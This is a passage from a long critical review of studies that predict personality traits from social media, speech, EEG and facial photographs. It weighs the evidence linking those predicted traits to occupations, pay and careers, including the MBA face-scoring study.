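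Two of the four outcomes on which the model did better, network size and Facebook activity, also describe the account that supplied the Likes. People who use Facebook a lot have more opportunity to Like things and collect friends, so a link between Likes and activity is expected. Field of study and substance use are better evidence because they lie outside Facebook, although students may Like pages about their subject and drinkers may Like pages about drink. Many Likes are also for brands, so this overlap between Likes and outcomes is an acute problem in research on consumer preferences.

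Disagreement between a model and a questionnaire can also be related to an outcome. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* (2020) compared people's self-reported traits with the traits predicted from their Likes and status updates, including Likes-based scores for 9,327 people from Youyou and colleagues' model. People whose predicted and self-reported traits matched more closely were more satisfied with their lives. The researchers interpreted a close match as a sign that people presented themselves authentically. Even if that interpretation is wrong, the finding is a reason not to treat the model's errors as random noise when the outcome is well-being.

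### Language that predicts income and intelligence

In *Latent human traits in the language of social media*, Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues (2018) ran a factor analysis on the words used by 49,139 American Facebook users, instead of training a model to predict questionnaire scores. Psychologists once derived the Big Five in a similar way from people's ratings of themselves. A statistical check suggested three factors, but the researchers kept five to allow a fair comparison with the Big Five. The resulting scores are not predicted Big Five traits, but they show what else a model can find in the same kind of text.

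The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, averaged over ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Each column is for a different set of predictors.

| Outcome | Age and gender | Big Five questionnaire | Five language factors | Language factors, age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | .283 | .037 | .362 | .375 |
| Intelligence test | .162 | .179 | .361 | .423 |
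| Number of Facebook friends | .052 | .183 | .125 | .148 |
| Life satisfaction | .053 | .486 | .165 | .207 |
| Depression | .103 | .407 | .293 | .227 |

Age probably explains part of why the language factors appear to predict income ten times as well as the Big Five do. The sample's median age was 22, and many people had yet to start a career. One factor, which Kulkarni and colleagues describe as capturing the behaviour of teenagers, correlates negatively with income. Age and gender alone reach a correlation of .283. Adding the language factors raises this to .375, or from about 8% to 14% of variance explained, and this gain is a fairer measure of what language contributes. The questionnaire added nothing to age and gender.

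The gain is even larger for intelligence, from about 3% of the variance to 18%. The questionnaire items that the factors predicted best included having a rich vocabulary and having difficulty with abstract ideas. These items belong to openness, but a person's vocabulary also shows in their posts and is related to intelligence test scores, so here too the gain probably has little to do with personality in the usual sense.

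The questionnaire did much better on life satisfaction and depression, which people also reported by questionnaire. This fits the objection about shared answering habits, although neuroticism and extraversion are strongly related to both outcomes anyway. The smaller differences in the table deserve some caution. Adding age and gender to the language factors *lowered* the correlation with depression from .293 to .227, which suggests these estimates are not very stable.

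The study supports the conclusion that Facebook posts contain information about income and intelligence that a 20-item Big Five questionnaire does not. It does not support the broader claim, sometimes drawn from it, that personality inferred from language predicts income better than questionnaires do. A model trained to predict openness from posts may pick up some of the information about income and intelligence. Its scores could then correlate with income more strongly than openness does, without being a better measure of openness.

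### Traits predicted from brain activity

In the brain-recording study covered in Novikov and colleagues' review, Li and colleagues (2019) predicted traits from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The predicted traits were more weakly related to other questionnaire measures than the questionnaire traits were.

An EEG recording contains no mentions of a person's job or hobbies, so that kind of leak is impossible, but preparing the data on all the participants, including the test set, may have introduced another. If the preparation uses the test participants' own personality scores, for instance to choose which brain signals to keep, information about those scores leaks into the predictions. The predictions will then partly reproduce the personality questionnaire's correlations with other questionnaires, even if the brain signals contain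 no information about personality. The observed pattern, a weaker version of the questionnaire's own, is what such a leak would produce, so the result is weak evidence until someone repeats it with a properly separate test set.

### Language models and spoken narratives

The newest evidence comes from a few minutes of speech rather than years of Facebook activity. In March 2026, Wright and colleagues published their zero-shot study of video diaries and recorded streams of thought in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The seven language models differed in accuracy, and their average score agreed best with the self-reports.

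The scores were related to people's emotions, stress and social behaviour, as well as to diagnoses and treatment. The study had just over 160 participants across its two samples, according to the University of Michigan. Even an analysis of all of them would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value was about .22 or more. Links with daily mood may well be that strong, but most links between personality and life outcomes are weaker once imperfect agreement between predicted and questionnaire scores has reduced them. A sample of this size therefore cannot settle whether the predicted scores relate to the wider range of outcomes linked to a trait as questionnaire scores do.

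Another difficulty is that the text can overlap with the outcomes, as it does in a follow-up study, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*. Participants had one minute to describe the most significant event of their day, including who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Six language models scored the transcripts, which averaged 120 words, for signs of psychopathology such as negative emotion and detachment. At the end of each day, participants rated themselves on 81 statements about the past 24 hours. Agreement between the model scores and the self-ratings is useful for monitoring symptoms. But someone who says on video that they felt miserable, and then reports feeling miserable, has given the same information twice. A link between a diary-based neuroticism score and that day's mood may therefore reflect how the person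 felt that day more than their lasting personality.

It is also unclear how well zero-shot scoring works on other material. Chawota and colleagues compared methods of scoring open-ended assessments for use by organisations and found that zero-shot scoring had the worst psychometric performance. Agreement with self-reports improved as they customised the models to the task.

The study with the best choice of outcomes is *Language-Based AI Modeling of Personality Traits and Pathology from Life Narrative Interviews*, by Oltmanns, Khandelwal and colleagues. They interviewed a representative community sample of 1,409 older adults in St. Louis, a third of them Black, for about 20 minutes each about their life stories. They then fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, on the transcripts. Its predictions correlated above .40 with questionnaire traits in people it had not been trained on. It predicted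 categories of personality disorder less well, though it had moderate success with borderline features.

Oltmanns and colleagues collected self-reports of physical functioning and depressive symptoms as outcomes, and asked people who knew the participants about their personality, general health and social functioning. Shared answering habits cannot explain a link between a participant's predicted traits and an acquaintance's report. The correlations with these measures supported the validity of the predicted Big Five traits, including in the test data for acquaintances' ratings of personality. Like ratings by Facebook friends, those ratings are closer to a second measure of the trait than to a life outcome. The reports of health and social functioning are more demanding tests, though a life story can easily mention an illness or a bereavement, and the model's predictions could reflect either.

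The full sample is just large enough to detect a correlation of .08 reliably, but a test set with a fifth of the participants, about 280 people, would detect it only about one time in four.

None of these studies followed people from the text to a later divorce, promotion or death, the kinds of outcome for which long-term studies of measured personality are most persuasive. Most of the outcomes already existed when the researchers obtained the posts or recordings, or arose within days. It is therefore still unknown whether language models can forecast relationships, education, health or careers. It is also unknown whether their results differ by age, gender or race, which Wright and colleagues did not test, according to the University of Michigan.

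## Do predicted traits differ between occupations?

Many people state their job on a public profile, so researchers can compare predicted traits across occupations in far larger samples than most studies described so far have used. In samples that large, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so it is more useful to compare their size with the differences between occupations on personality questionnaires.

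### Occupational differences on questionnaires

*Personality Profiles of 263 Occupations* (Anni, Vainik and Mõttus, 2024) analysed data from 68,540 Estonian adults in a national biobank. The participants answered a long personality questionnaire and wrote down their main occupation. After dropping occupations with fewer than 25 people and capping the largest at 1,000, the researchers had 59,027 people in 263 occupations. For nearly 20,000 participants, someone who knew them well, usually a partner, also rated their personality.

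The table shows the share of each trait's variance that occupation explains. The last column compares the ten highest-scoring occupations with the ten lowest, in standard deviations of the trait.

| Trait | Self-ratings | Self-ratings, adjusted for age and gender | Acquaintances' ratings, adjusted | Gap between top and bottom ten (adjusted self-ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1.11 |
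| Extraversion | 7% | 4% | 4% | .92 |
| Neuroticism | 7% | 3% | 3% | .78 |
| Conscientiousness | 2% | 2% | 3% | .69 |
| Agreeableness | 4% | 2% | 3% | .63 |

With this many groups, chance alone would make occupation explain about 0.4% of the variance in the self-ratings and 0.9% in the acquaintances' ratings, so occupation is related to all five traits, but only weakly to agreeableness and conscientiousness. The 7% for openness is equivalent to a correlation of .26, above the average of .20 between traits and life outcomes. Some narrower characteristics differ more. For example, occupation explained 12% of the variance in answers to "Want to be in charge".

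Adjusting for age and gender more than halves the figure for neuroticism. A predicted neuroticism score that partly reflects gender would therefore differ between occupations even if it contained no information about neuroticism.

Occupations ranked similarly whether people rated themselves or acquaintances rated them, with correlations of .63 to .90. The ranking also resembled that of a British study which used only three items per trait. After adjustment for age and gender, the correlations between the two countries ranged from .25 for agreeableness to .63 for openness, so this benchmark is least certain for agreeableness.

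### Occupations on Twitter

Kern, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) ran the largest study of predicted traits and occupation, *Social media-predicted personality traits and values…*. They found 1.5 million English-speaking Twitter users whose profiles gave one of 15,000 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They ran each user's latest 200 tweets through Personality Insights, a commercial IBM service that scores people on the Big Five and on five values, such as tradition and achievement. There was enough text to score 128,279 users in 3,513 occupations.

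IBM trained the service on tweets by people who had answered a personality questionnaire. *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2019) reports, from IBM's own account, that the service's scores correlated with self-reports at .33 on average. If the service's errors are unrelated to occupation, the gaps between occupations should be about a third as large as on questionnaires, and occupation should explain about a ninth as much of the variance. For openness, that share would fall from 8% to 0.9%.

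Hickman and colleagues tested the service on transcripts of short video interviews with 166 people. Its scores correlated with self-reports at .18 for openness, .17 for agreeableness and about .05 for extraversion and conscientiousness. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.20 with self-reports and −.41 with observers' ratings, so people the service scored as more neurotic tended to be rated less neurotic, both by themselves and by observers. Tweets are closer than interview transcripts to what IBM designed the service for, but the result is a reason for caution about its neuroticism scores.

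Kern and colleagues began with 1,035 users in nine occupations and found most of them through public lists, such as tennis rankings. The table compares three of their occupational profiles with those of the closest occupations in the Estonian data. GitHub is a website where programmers share code.

| Twitter users | Predicted traits | Closest Estonian occupation | Questionnaire traits, in standard deviations from the average |
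|---|---|---|---|
| Top GitHub contributors | High openness; low extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness | Software developers | Extraversion −.51, agreeableness +.30 |
| Chief information officers | High openness and emotional stability; low agreeableness | Managers of information technology services | Openness +.56, emotional stability +.32 |
| Leading chemists and "science stars" | High openness; low agreeableness and conscientiousness | Research professionals | Openness +.61, agreeableness +.26 |

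The two sources agree on openness, extraversion and emotional stability wherever the table allows a comparison, but they disagree on agreeableness for both programmers and scientists. The Estonian figures may be unusual, since Anni and colleagues were surprised to find electronics engineers at the top for agreeableness, while the British study had electrical engineers near the bottom. Or the IBM service may score some people as disagreeable only because of how they write. Swearing lowered predicted agreeableness in Park and colleagues' Facebook model, and an earlier Twitter study found that software engineers swear more than people in other jobs.

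The earlier study, *What the Language You Tweet Says About Your Occupation* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2016), also used the IBM service, but took people's occupations from LinkedIn instead of Twitter. For 9,800 people with accounts on both sites, it grouped the skills that colleagues had endorsed into eight kinds of job, such as marketing and design. Managers had the highest predicted extraversion and software engineers the lowest, which fits both the questionnaires and Kern and colleagues' results. This agreement is useful support because the job information came from a different source, but any systematic error in the IBM service would affect both studies in the same way.

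Kern and colleagues also compared 621 programmers who differed in activity and number of followers on GitHub. The most active and most followed had the most distinctive profiles, while the least active were similar to Twitter users in general. The researchers took this as a sign that the most successful people in an occupation fit its profile best. But a weak measure would also make the less active programmers look like other Twitter users. If ordinary programmers are half a standard deviation below average in extraversion, a score that correlates at .33 with questionnaire results would put them only about a sixth of a standard deviation below. The top contributors' profile may stand out simply because they tweet more about software.

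### The map of occupations

For a larger comparison, Kern and colleagues used the 1,227 occupations with at least 50 users each, 101,152 people in all. They described each occupation by its median scores on the five traits and five values, then measured the straight-line distance between each pair of occupations' sets of ten scores. An algorithm sorted the occupations into 20 clusters. They also drew a two-dimensional map of the results, on which technology and science jobs are close together, as are jobs in music, fashion, the arts and education.

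The researchers had expected occupations from the same category of the official US classification to cluster together. Many did, which they took as support for the map. They looked for explanations for the ones that didn't. Nurse managers, for example, were grouped with campaigners and box office managers instead of other medical jobs, which the researchers attributed to shared skills such as handling customers and stress. They suggested that other mismatches might reveal how occupations are changing. These explanations may be right, but if mismatches are treated as informative too, no result could count against the map. The paper's main text gives no figure for how closely the clusters match the official categories.

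Anni and colleagues drew a similar map of occupations using traits measured by questionnaire. Their map also broadly followed an official classification, with exceptions such as travel guides, who were closer to language teachers than to other service workers. Correlating the distances between occupations on the two maps would be a much stronger test of the Twitter scores than judging whether either map looks plausible.

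### Can predicted traits identify someone's occupation?

Kern and colleagues next trained classifiers to distinguish ten occupations: teachers, school principals, superintendents, software engineers, data scientists, executive chefs, athletics directors, campaigners, manufacturers and agents. They used 955 people from each, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifiers used only the predicted scores for the five traits, the five values, or all ten. In tenfold cross-validation, all five algorithms were right more than 70% of the time. The traits predicted occupation slightly better than the values did, and combining them raised accuracy by almost 10%. Even if the 70% refers to the combined scores, the traits alone must have reached about 60%.

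This is far more than differences in personality should allow. A rough calculation can assume that the ten occupations differ on questionnaire traits as much as occupations typically do in the Estonian data before adjustment for age and gender, and that the traits are uncorrelated and normally distributed within each occupation. The best possible classifier would then be about 20% accurate with questionnaire scores, and about 13% accurate with predicted scores that correlate with them at .33. If the ten occupations were twice as far apart, accuracy with questionnaire scores would still be only about 35%.

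The predicted scores must therefore contain a good deal of information about occupation that Big Five questionnaires do not. An obvious possible source is people's tweets about their work. The classifier often confused data scientists with software engineers, and principals with superintendents, but these mistakes don't show whether it relied on personality or vocabulary, because each pair probably shares both. Hu and colleagues' classifier was right more than 80% of the time, but it used features of the language itself, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the traits contribute.

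The test was also easier than identifying an occupation in practice, where there are thousands of possibilities and some are much more common than others.

### Why group differences say little about one person

A well-established trait difference between occupations may still be of little use for predicting an individual's job. Suppose two occupations differ in average extraversion by 0.3 standard deviations, with the same bell-shaped spread in each. With 955 people from each, the difference would be more than six times its standard error, leaving no serious doubt that it exists. But the two distributions would overlap by 88%, and assigning each person to the occupation with the nearer average would be right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

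If two occupations differ by 0.3 standard deviations on a questionnaire trait, the expected difference in a predicted trait that correlates with the questionnaire at .33 is 0.1, and the accuracy of telling the occupations apart falls to 52%. Using more traits helps a little. Two occupations that differ by 0.3 on all five traits could be told apart 63% of the time with questionnaire scores. Even between the ten most open occupations, which include artists and psychologists, and the ten least open, which include plumbers and bus drivers, the difference in openness allows only about 71% accuracy.

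A guess at someone's job based on their traits is less likely to be right when the job is rare. If an occupation employs 1% of workers, and the people in it average 0.3 standard deviations above everyone else in extraversion, a person two standard deviations above average has a 1.7% chance of working in it.

A difference of 0.3 standard deviations is also larger than many real differences in traits. In the Estonian data, 57% of occupations were within that distance of the population average on all five traits. Anni and colleagues conclude that it is hard to find a specific match for many jobs and many people.

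Some researchers therefore recommend using predicted traits only to compare groups. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits* (2020), a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of .34 between questionnaire traits and predictions from Facebook data, and concluded that this was too low for assessing individuals but might be useful for groups. In *Predicting Personality from Social Media Text*, Golbeck (2016) tested a different commercial service on nearly 9,000 social media users. The typical error was 15% to 30%, though a preliminary analysis suggested that relative scores between groups might still be accurate.

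Averaging over hundreds of people cancels out random errors, but not an error that everyone in the group shares. If a model scores programmers' blunt or technical language as disagreeable, a larger sample of programmers will only make the wrong average more precise. In a BBC Worklife article quoted on Online Gravity, a co-author's website, Kern explained that the study had not tested whether the scores were right for each person, and that its finding was the consistency within occupations. That consistency could occur even if the scores shared an error.

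### Predicting the personality of teachers and entertainers from their faces

Photographs of faces avoid one problem with tweets, which can contain sentences about work. In *Physiognomy*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on photographs of 186 students at a Chinese college. The students had taken the 16PF, an older questionnaire that measures 16 traits, which can be combined into four broader ones. The researchers then applied the network to pictures of entertainers and teachers from the internet.

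They report that the entertainers scored high on reasoning and liveliness and low on emotional stability, while the teachers scored high on liveliness and extraversion. They thought these results described both groups well, reasoning that entertainers learn fast and teachers are good at communicating with students. But they had not said in advance which results they expected, and with 20 traits, some results will seem to fit almost any occupation. They also don't report the number of pictures, the average scores or any statistical comparison between the two groups.

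In the Estonian questionnaire data, actors scored 0.79 standard deviations above average in neuroticism, the highest of any occupation, and about half a standard deviation above average in extraversion and openness. The low emotional stability and high liveliness predicted for entertainers fit this pattern. Language, secondary and university teachers were among the most open occupations, and Anni and colleagues also expected teachers to be highly agreeable, based on earlier studies. Teachers might therefore score higher than entertainers on warmth and emotional stability, and perhaps on rule-consciousness, the 16PF trait of following rules and conventions. Zhang and colleagues mention neither warmth nor rule-consciousness when they describe the two groups, although rule-consciousness was the trait their network seemed to predict best.

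The network also may not have measured personality at all. It sorted students into high and low scorers on rule-consciousness with 82% accuracy, but the researchers do not report how many students were in each category. If about 80% were high scorers, labeling every student a high scorer would have been nearly as accurate. When the network predicted the scores themselves rather than the categories, the researchers found no evident linear correlation with the students' answers. For reasoning, on which entertainers supposedly excelled, it sorted students with only 58% accuracy.

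Both groups scored high on liveliness, but this may be due to how the pictures were taken. The students sat in front of a white background, while the other pictures came from the internet, and differences in lighting or camera could shift everyone's scores in the same direction. A control group of internet pictures of people in other jobs would have shown whether this had happened. The study is too poorly documented to count as evidence for or against the validity of traits predicted from faces.

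### Does a matching job make people better off?

Kern and colleagues propose using their method for career guidance. This depends on three claims: that predicted traits differ between occupations, that these traits can be used to identify a person's occupation, and that people do better in jobs whose typical profile matches their own. The data strongly support the first claim. They also support the second for ten equally common occupations, although much of the success in identifying occupations probably has little to do with personality. They do not test the third, because the researchers did not measure whether people were satisfied, well paid or good at their jobs.

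The third claim is plausible. Kern and colleagues cite a study of 8,458 workers by Denissen and colleagues, in which those whose jobs fitted their personality earned up to 10% more. But that study did not use predicted traits, and a system that identifies programmers by their vocabulary would tend to recommend programming to people who already talk about it.

The average traits of people in a job are not necessarily the ideal traits for it. Actors' high neuroticism does not mean that neurotic people would be happier as actors. Occupations can differ because people choose jobs that suit them, because employers select for certain traits, or because the work changes people. The Estonian Flight Academy screens applicants for stress tolerance, which helps explain why pilots are among the least neurotic workers. Rossetti (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*,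 notes that studies generally find people's traits to be more similar within occupations than between them, but that how this similarity arises has been little studied.

*Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling* (2026) used language models to write Big Five and vocational interest profiles for all 1,636 occupations in China's official classification, starting from the jobs rather than the people in them. For 80% of the occupations, the models could base both profiles on O*NET, a US database of job requirements. Predicted traits could be tested against such profiles, but people in a job may not have the traits it is thought to require. Anni and colleagues found that an occupation's average agreeableness was not significantly related to any of O*NET's 16 work style ratings, including concern for others.

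To test the third claim, researchers would need to predict people's traits before they enter an occupation, then follow them to see whether those closer to the occupation's trait profile are more satisfied, perform better or stay longer. They would also need to show that the predicted traits improve on simpler information, such as which jobs people say interest them.

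## Do traits predicted from faces forecast pay and careers?

Zhang and colleagues' study of photographs of teachers and entertainers was largely inconclusive, but a much larger study has since examined business graduates. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used a face model to score the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 people with MBA degrees on five personality traits. They report that these scores, which they call the "Photo Big 5", predict the rank of a person's business school, their pay, their job changes and their career advancement.

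### The face model

The scores come from a model described by Kachur, Osin and colleagues in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020). The team, from two Moscow universities and two companies, recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through advertisements on social networks. After screening, 12,447 people remained, who had answered a 75-item questionnaire and supplied 31,367 photographs of themselves.

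The model uses two neural networks. The first, trained on about two million photographs from the internet, turns a face into 128 numbers that should differ between people but stay the same across photographs of one person. The second predicts the five questionnaire traits from those numbers. The researchers trained separate versions for men and women and tested them on 505 men and 740 women who were not in the training data.

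| Trait | Agreement with self-reports, men | Agreement with self-reports, women |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .36 | .34 |
| Neuroticism | .21 | .28 |
| Agreeableness | .21 | .24 |
| Extraversion | .19 | .27 |
| Openness | .19 | .14 |

The correlations average .24. At that level, a model given two random people picks the one with more of a trait 58% of the time. Guenzel and colleagues call the correlations comparable to those between self-reports and peer ratings, which range from .30 to .41, but only the correlation for conscientiousness reaches that range.

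Kachur and colleagues give four reasons why faces and personality might be related. Genes influence both, and so do hormones before and after birth. The way others treat people because of their looks may also shape their personalities, and habitual expressions may leave wrinkles or develop certain muscles. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test any of these explanations. Volunteers chose their own photographs, so make-up, camera angle and slight expressions could also carry information about personality. The researchers could not separate these from the shape of the face.

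Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, use the model as an example of revived physiognomy, the practice of reading character from faces. They object that Kachur and colleagues treat accurate prediction as evidence that face and personality have a common cause. The objection is logically sound but a little unfair to Kachur and colleagues' paper. The "potential biological basis" that Andrews and colleagues quote refers to the correlations among the five predicted traits, and Kachur and colleagues immediately add that differences in picture quality could explain those too. A score could also be valid without any biological link, for instance if conscientious people take neater photographs. Its validity on LinkedIn would then depend heavily on whether the same cues indicate the same traits there.

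### Results for MBA graduates

The NBER abstract gives no percentages for pay. The figures here come from the March 2025 version of Guenzel and colleagues' paper. The November 2024 version has the same main figures but describes them in more causal language.

The researchers began with 235,930 LinkedIn members who graduated from one of the top 110 full-time US MBA programmes between 2000 and 2023. Of these, 146,326 had a profile picture, and the model could score 109,555 of them. Restricting the sample to people whose first job was in the United States left 70,593 men and 26,316 women.

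They regressed each outcome on all five scores at once, separately for men and women. The full set of controls includes graduation year, race, age at graduation and, except when school rank is the outcome, the school. It also includes software estimates, made from the photograph, of attractiveness, apparent age, facial expression, glasses, blur and signs of digital editing.

The main result is the gap between the fifth of people with the most "desirable" traits and the fifth with the least. For pay in the first job after the MBA, the gap was 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women when the researchers controlled only for graduation year, and 4.3% and 4.7% with all the controls. The table shows the gaps with all the controls for five outcomes. Its last two columns give rough estimates, based on the paper's standard errors, of what the gap would be if five random numbers replaced the scores.

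| Outcome | Men | Women | Random scores, men | Random scores, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School rank | 2.6 places | 6.6 places | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| First pay | 4.3% | 4.7% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Pay growth, first job to fifth year | 2.2% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Seniority of first job (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Length of first job | 20% | 37% | 2% | 4% |

The links with school rank, first pay, seniority and length of the first job are too strong to be chance, but those with pay growth could be. Men's predicted conscientiousness has a significant coefficient for pay growth, but the men's gap for all five traits together is close to what random numbers would give, and the women's gap is slightly smaller than that. A footnote in the paper reports seniority gaps of 7.3% and 9.9%, but the results table gives them in steps on the seven-step scale, where they amount to only 2%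 or 3% of the average.

Even the clear links are weak. The five scores alone explain 0.1% of the variance in men's school rank and 1.2% in women's. The gaps in first pay of 8.4% and 11.8% correspond to correlations of about .06 and .08, which fall to about .03 after controls. The largest difference in the table, 37% in how long women stayed in their first job, corresponds to a correlation of about .13. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the variation in careers is unexplained, and argue that employers already use weak predictors such as school rank.

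A model with an agreement of .24 should produce weak correlations, because errors in its predictions weaken any true link. But if those errors correlated with pay at just .03, they would produce a link as strong as the one that remains after controls, even if personality contributed nothing.

### How the "desirable" score is built

Nobody decided beforehand which traits were desirable. The regression estimates a coefficient *b* for each trait, and the researchers use the coefficients to give each person a score:

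D = b₁A + b₂C + b₃E + b₄N + b₅O

The letters stand for the five predicted traits. The researchers then rank people by D and subtract the bottom fifth's average D from the top fifth's. If D follows a bell curve, the difference is about 2.8 times its standard deviation.

The coefficients are chosen to fit the outcome, so D always points towards higher pay and the gap cannot be negative. Even random numbers would produce a gap, because they get small coefficients by chance. The inflation is modest in a large sample, but it matters in the paper's check on 1,374 students from several leading programmes, whose grades and admission test scores were available. The pay regressions gave gaps of 22% for the 883 men and 15.5% for the 217 women. Random scores would give roughly 14% for the men and 15% to 20% for the women, and none of the women's traits was significant. Guenzel and colleagues describe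 these results as similar to those of the full sample, but the results for women are no evidence of a link between the inferred traits and pay.

They also stress that adding the grades and test scores barely changed the gaps. A small change was likely anyway, because most of these measures hardly predicted pay among the students, and the men with higher undergraduate grades earned less.

The traits that count as "desirable" also differ from regression to regression. Predicted extraversion is associated with higher pay but a lower-ranked school. In women, predicted conscientiousness is associated with higher first pay but slower pay growth. Even for the same outcome, the definition changes with the controls. For men's first pay, agreeableness contributes most to desirability when there are few controls, but extraversion contributes most when all the controls are included.

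The paper's coefficients and the correlations among the scores imply that D with few controls and D with all controls correlate at approximately zero for men and about .15 for women. It is misleading to say that controls cut the pay advantage of desirable men from 8.4% to 4.3%, because the two figures are based on almost unrelated rankings of the same men.

Guenzel and colleagues compare the pay gap for the five traits with the gap between Black and White graduates, which was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women with all controls. But the racial gap is an average difference between two fixed groups, while the trait gap is between the extremes of a score fitted to pay. Their comparison with attractiveness is also uneven, because it sets the men's 4.3% trait gap against the 1.4% that goes with *one standard deviation* of attractiveness. The gap between the most and least attractive fifths would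 be about 3.9%, nearly as large. Without controls for school and age at graduation, it would be about 10%, roughly twice the 4.6% for the traits.

A fairer design would estimate the coefficients in one half of the sample and measure the gap in the other half. Taking the coefficients from questionnaire studies would be better still, because the traits could then turn out to be linked with lower pay.

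### Estimated pay and later photographs

The study uses estimated rather than actual salaries. Revelio Labs, which supplied the LinkedIn data, estimates pay from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, using sources such as visa applications and job advertisements. Two people with the same job, employer, location and experience would therefore get much the same estimate, even if one earned far more. The results are about who gets into which kinds of jobs and firms, and cannot show whether people with certain traits earn more than colleagues in the same position.

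Guenzel and colleagues disclose this and report that the results for seniority agree with those for pay. But seniority is an input to the pay estimate, so the two were likely to agree. School rank and length of employment are better outcomes because they come from people's profiles and don't depend on the pay model.

The order of events is a more basic problem for a study of forecasting. The men were on average 30 when they finished their MBA but look 34 in their photographs, so many of the pictures must date from years after the first job whose pay they supposedly predict. Success could have changed the men's photographs, for example by letting them hire a better photographer, or it could have changed their personalities. *A bigger paycheck tends to come with personality changes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 11 long-running studies with up to 134,515 workers. Pay rises tended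 to come before small increases in conscientiousness and emotional stability and slight decreases in agreeableness and extraversion. Changes in personality also predicted later changes in pay.

When the photo was taken may matter for the length of the first job too. People often replace their LinkedIn picture when they change jobs, so those who stay in the same job may have older pictures. The controls for apparent age and graduation year should account for some of this, but software estimates age imprecisely.

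The researchers had photographs suitable for a forecast, from the student directories of the leading programmes. But to analyse pay, they used whichever picture was available and averaged the scores when they had two.

### Do the scores measure these graduates' personality?

Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* criticises the researchers for not checking whether the scores were accurate for the graduates in the study, none of whom had taken a Big Five test. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?*, published by the business school where two of the researchers work, confirms that the graduates took no such test and responds that the model had been validated on other large datasets.

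Kachur and colleagues' validation may not carry over to the LinkedIn photos that Guenzel and colleagues used. Kachur and colleagues' volunteers were Russian-speaking and mostly White, and were told to look straight at the camera with a neutral expression and no make-up, whereas LinkedIn users choose pictures to impress employers. Guenzel and colleagues also used an updated model, trained on a sample that had grown to 128,453 people, but the agreement figures they quote are for the 2020 version.

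The correlations among men's scores suggest that something important changed between the two studies.

| Pair of traits (men) | Questionnaire, Kachur and colleagues | Predicted, Kachur and colleagues | Predicted, MBA graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | .41 | .55 | −.30 |
| Agreeableness and extraversion | .32 | .34 | −.40 |
| Conscientiousness and extraversion | .38 | .32 | .70 |
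| Conscientiousness and openness | −.12 | −.40 | .64 |
| Extraversion and openness | .25 | −.09 | .74 |

Guenzel and colleagues note that both studies found sizeable correlations among the scores, but for men several have opposite signs in the two studies. In the MBA sample, men who score high on one of conscientiousness, extraversion and openness tend to score high on the other two and low on agreeableness. Questionnaires do not show this pattern. Selecting people for business school can change how traits correlate, but it is unlikely to turn a correlation of −.40 into one of .64. More plausibly, the three scores reflect some shared feature of the faces or the pictures. The economics blog Marginal Revolution commented favourably on the paper in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), but the blogger admitted being unable to say in simple terms what the five traits are.

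Some evidence from outside the Russian data also shows agreement with questionnaires. In slides from February 2025, Guenzel and colleagues report average correlations between face scores and survey-measured traits of .17 for 544 men and .19 for 380 women. The slides list this check among the results for leading MBA programmes, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the graduates took no personality test, and the March 2025 version omits it. If the figures are right, the face scores contain some information about personality in this kind of sample. They account for about 3% of the variance, less than in the 2020 test, and the averages could include a trait with no agreement at all.

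The March 2025 version relies instead on a test of stability. For 273 people, the researchers compared scores from the LinkedIn picture with scores from a directory picture that was on average eight years older and often black and white. Lines fitted to predict one score from the other had slopes of .57 to .69. This is good evidence that lighting, clothes and the occasion do not determine the scores.

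They add that the slopes rise to between .93 and .96 if the line has to pass through zero. These higher slopes mean very little, because the scores run from 0 to 1, with an average near .5 and a standard deviation of about .12. With scores like these, a line through zero would have a slope of about .95 even if the two sets were unrelated.

Stable scores do not show that the model measures personality. A score for jaw width would also hold steady for eight years. Stability is almost guaranteed here because the first stage of the 2020 model is designed to produce the same 128 numbers from different pictures of one person. If the update kept that design, a second stage with random weights would also give stable scores. Guenzel warns in the Wharton article that personal growth might not show in someone's face, in which case the score would stay the same while the trait changed.

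Faces also carry information about age, race, attractiveness and social class, which are all related to careers. The scores reflect some of this information, as the effect of the controls shows. Among men, higher agreeableness scores were associated with slightly lower-ranked schools before the researchers controlled for race, and with higher-ranked schools afterwards. Adding controls for attractiveness and the features of the photograph reduced the men's gap in first pay from 10.9% to 4.6%.

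Controls remove such influences only as well as they measure them, and software inferred most of the controls here. The researchers' race categories correlated with the students' own descriptions at between .51 (Hispanic) and .77 (Black). Whatever the categories miss can still link the face scores with pay. The controls also leave out family background, weight, and the condition of skin and teeth. In the slides, Guenzel and colleagues say that clothes, make-up and haircuts hardly affect the scores. This partly addresses the concern about grooming, but it doesn't rule out an effect from lasting signs of wealth.

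If employers prefer candidates who look outgoing, extraversion predicted from faces could be related to pay even if personality itself had no effect on pay. Guenzel and colleagues list other people's perceptions among the possible links between faces and personality, but leave the mechanism to other researchers.

### Comparison with questionnaire studies

Guenzel and colleagues argue that their coefficients resemble those from questionnaire studies. For each study, they divide the five coefficients by the largest absolute value among them and plot the results side by side. This scaling hides how strong the associations are, as Park and colleagues' column-vector correlations did.

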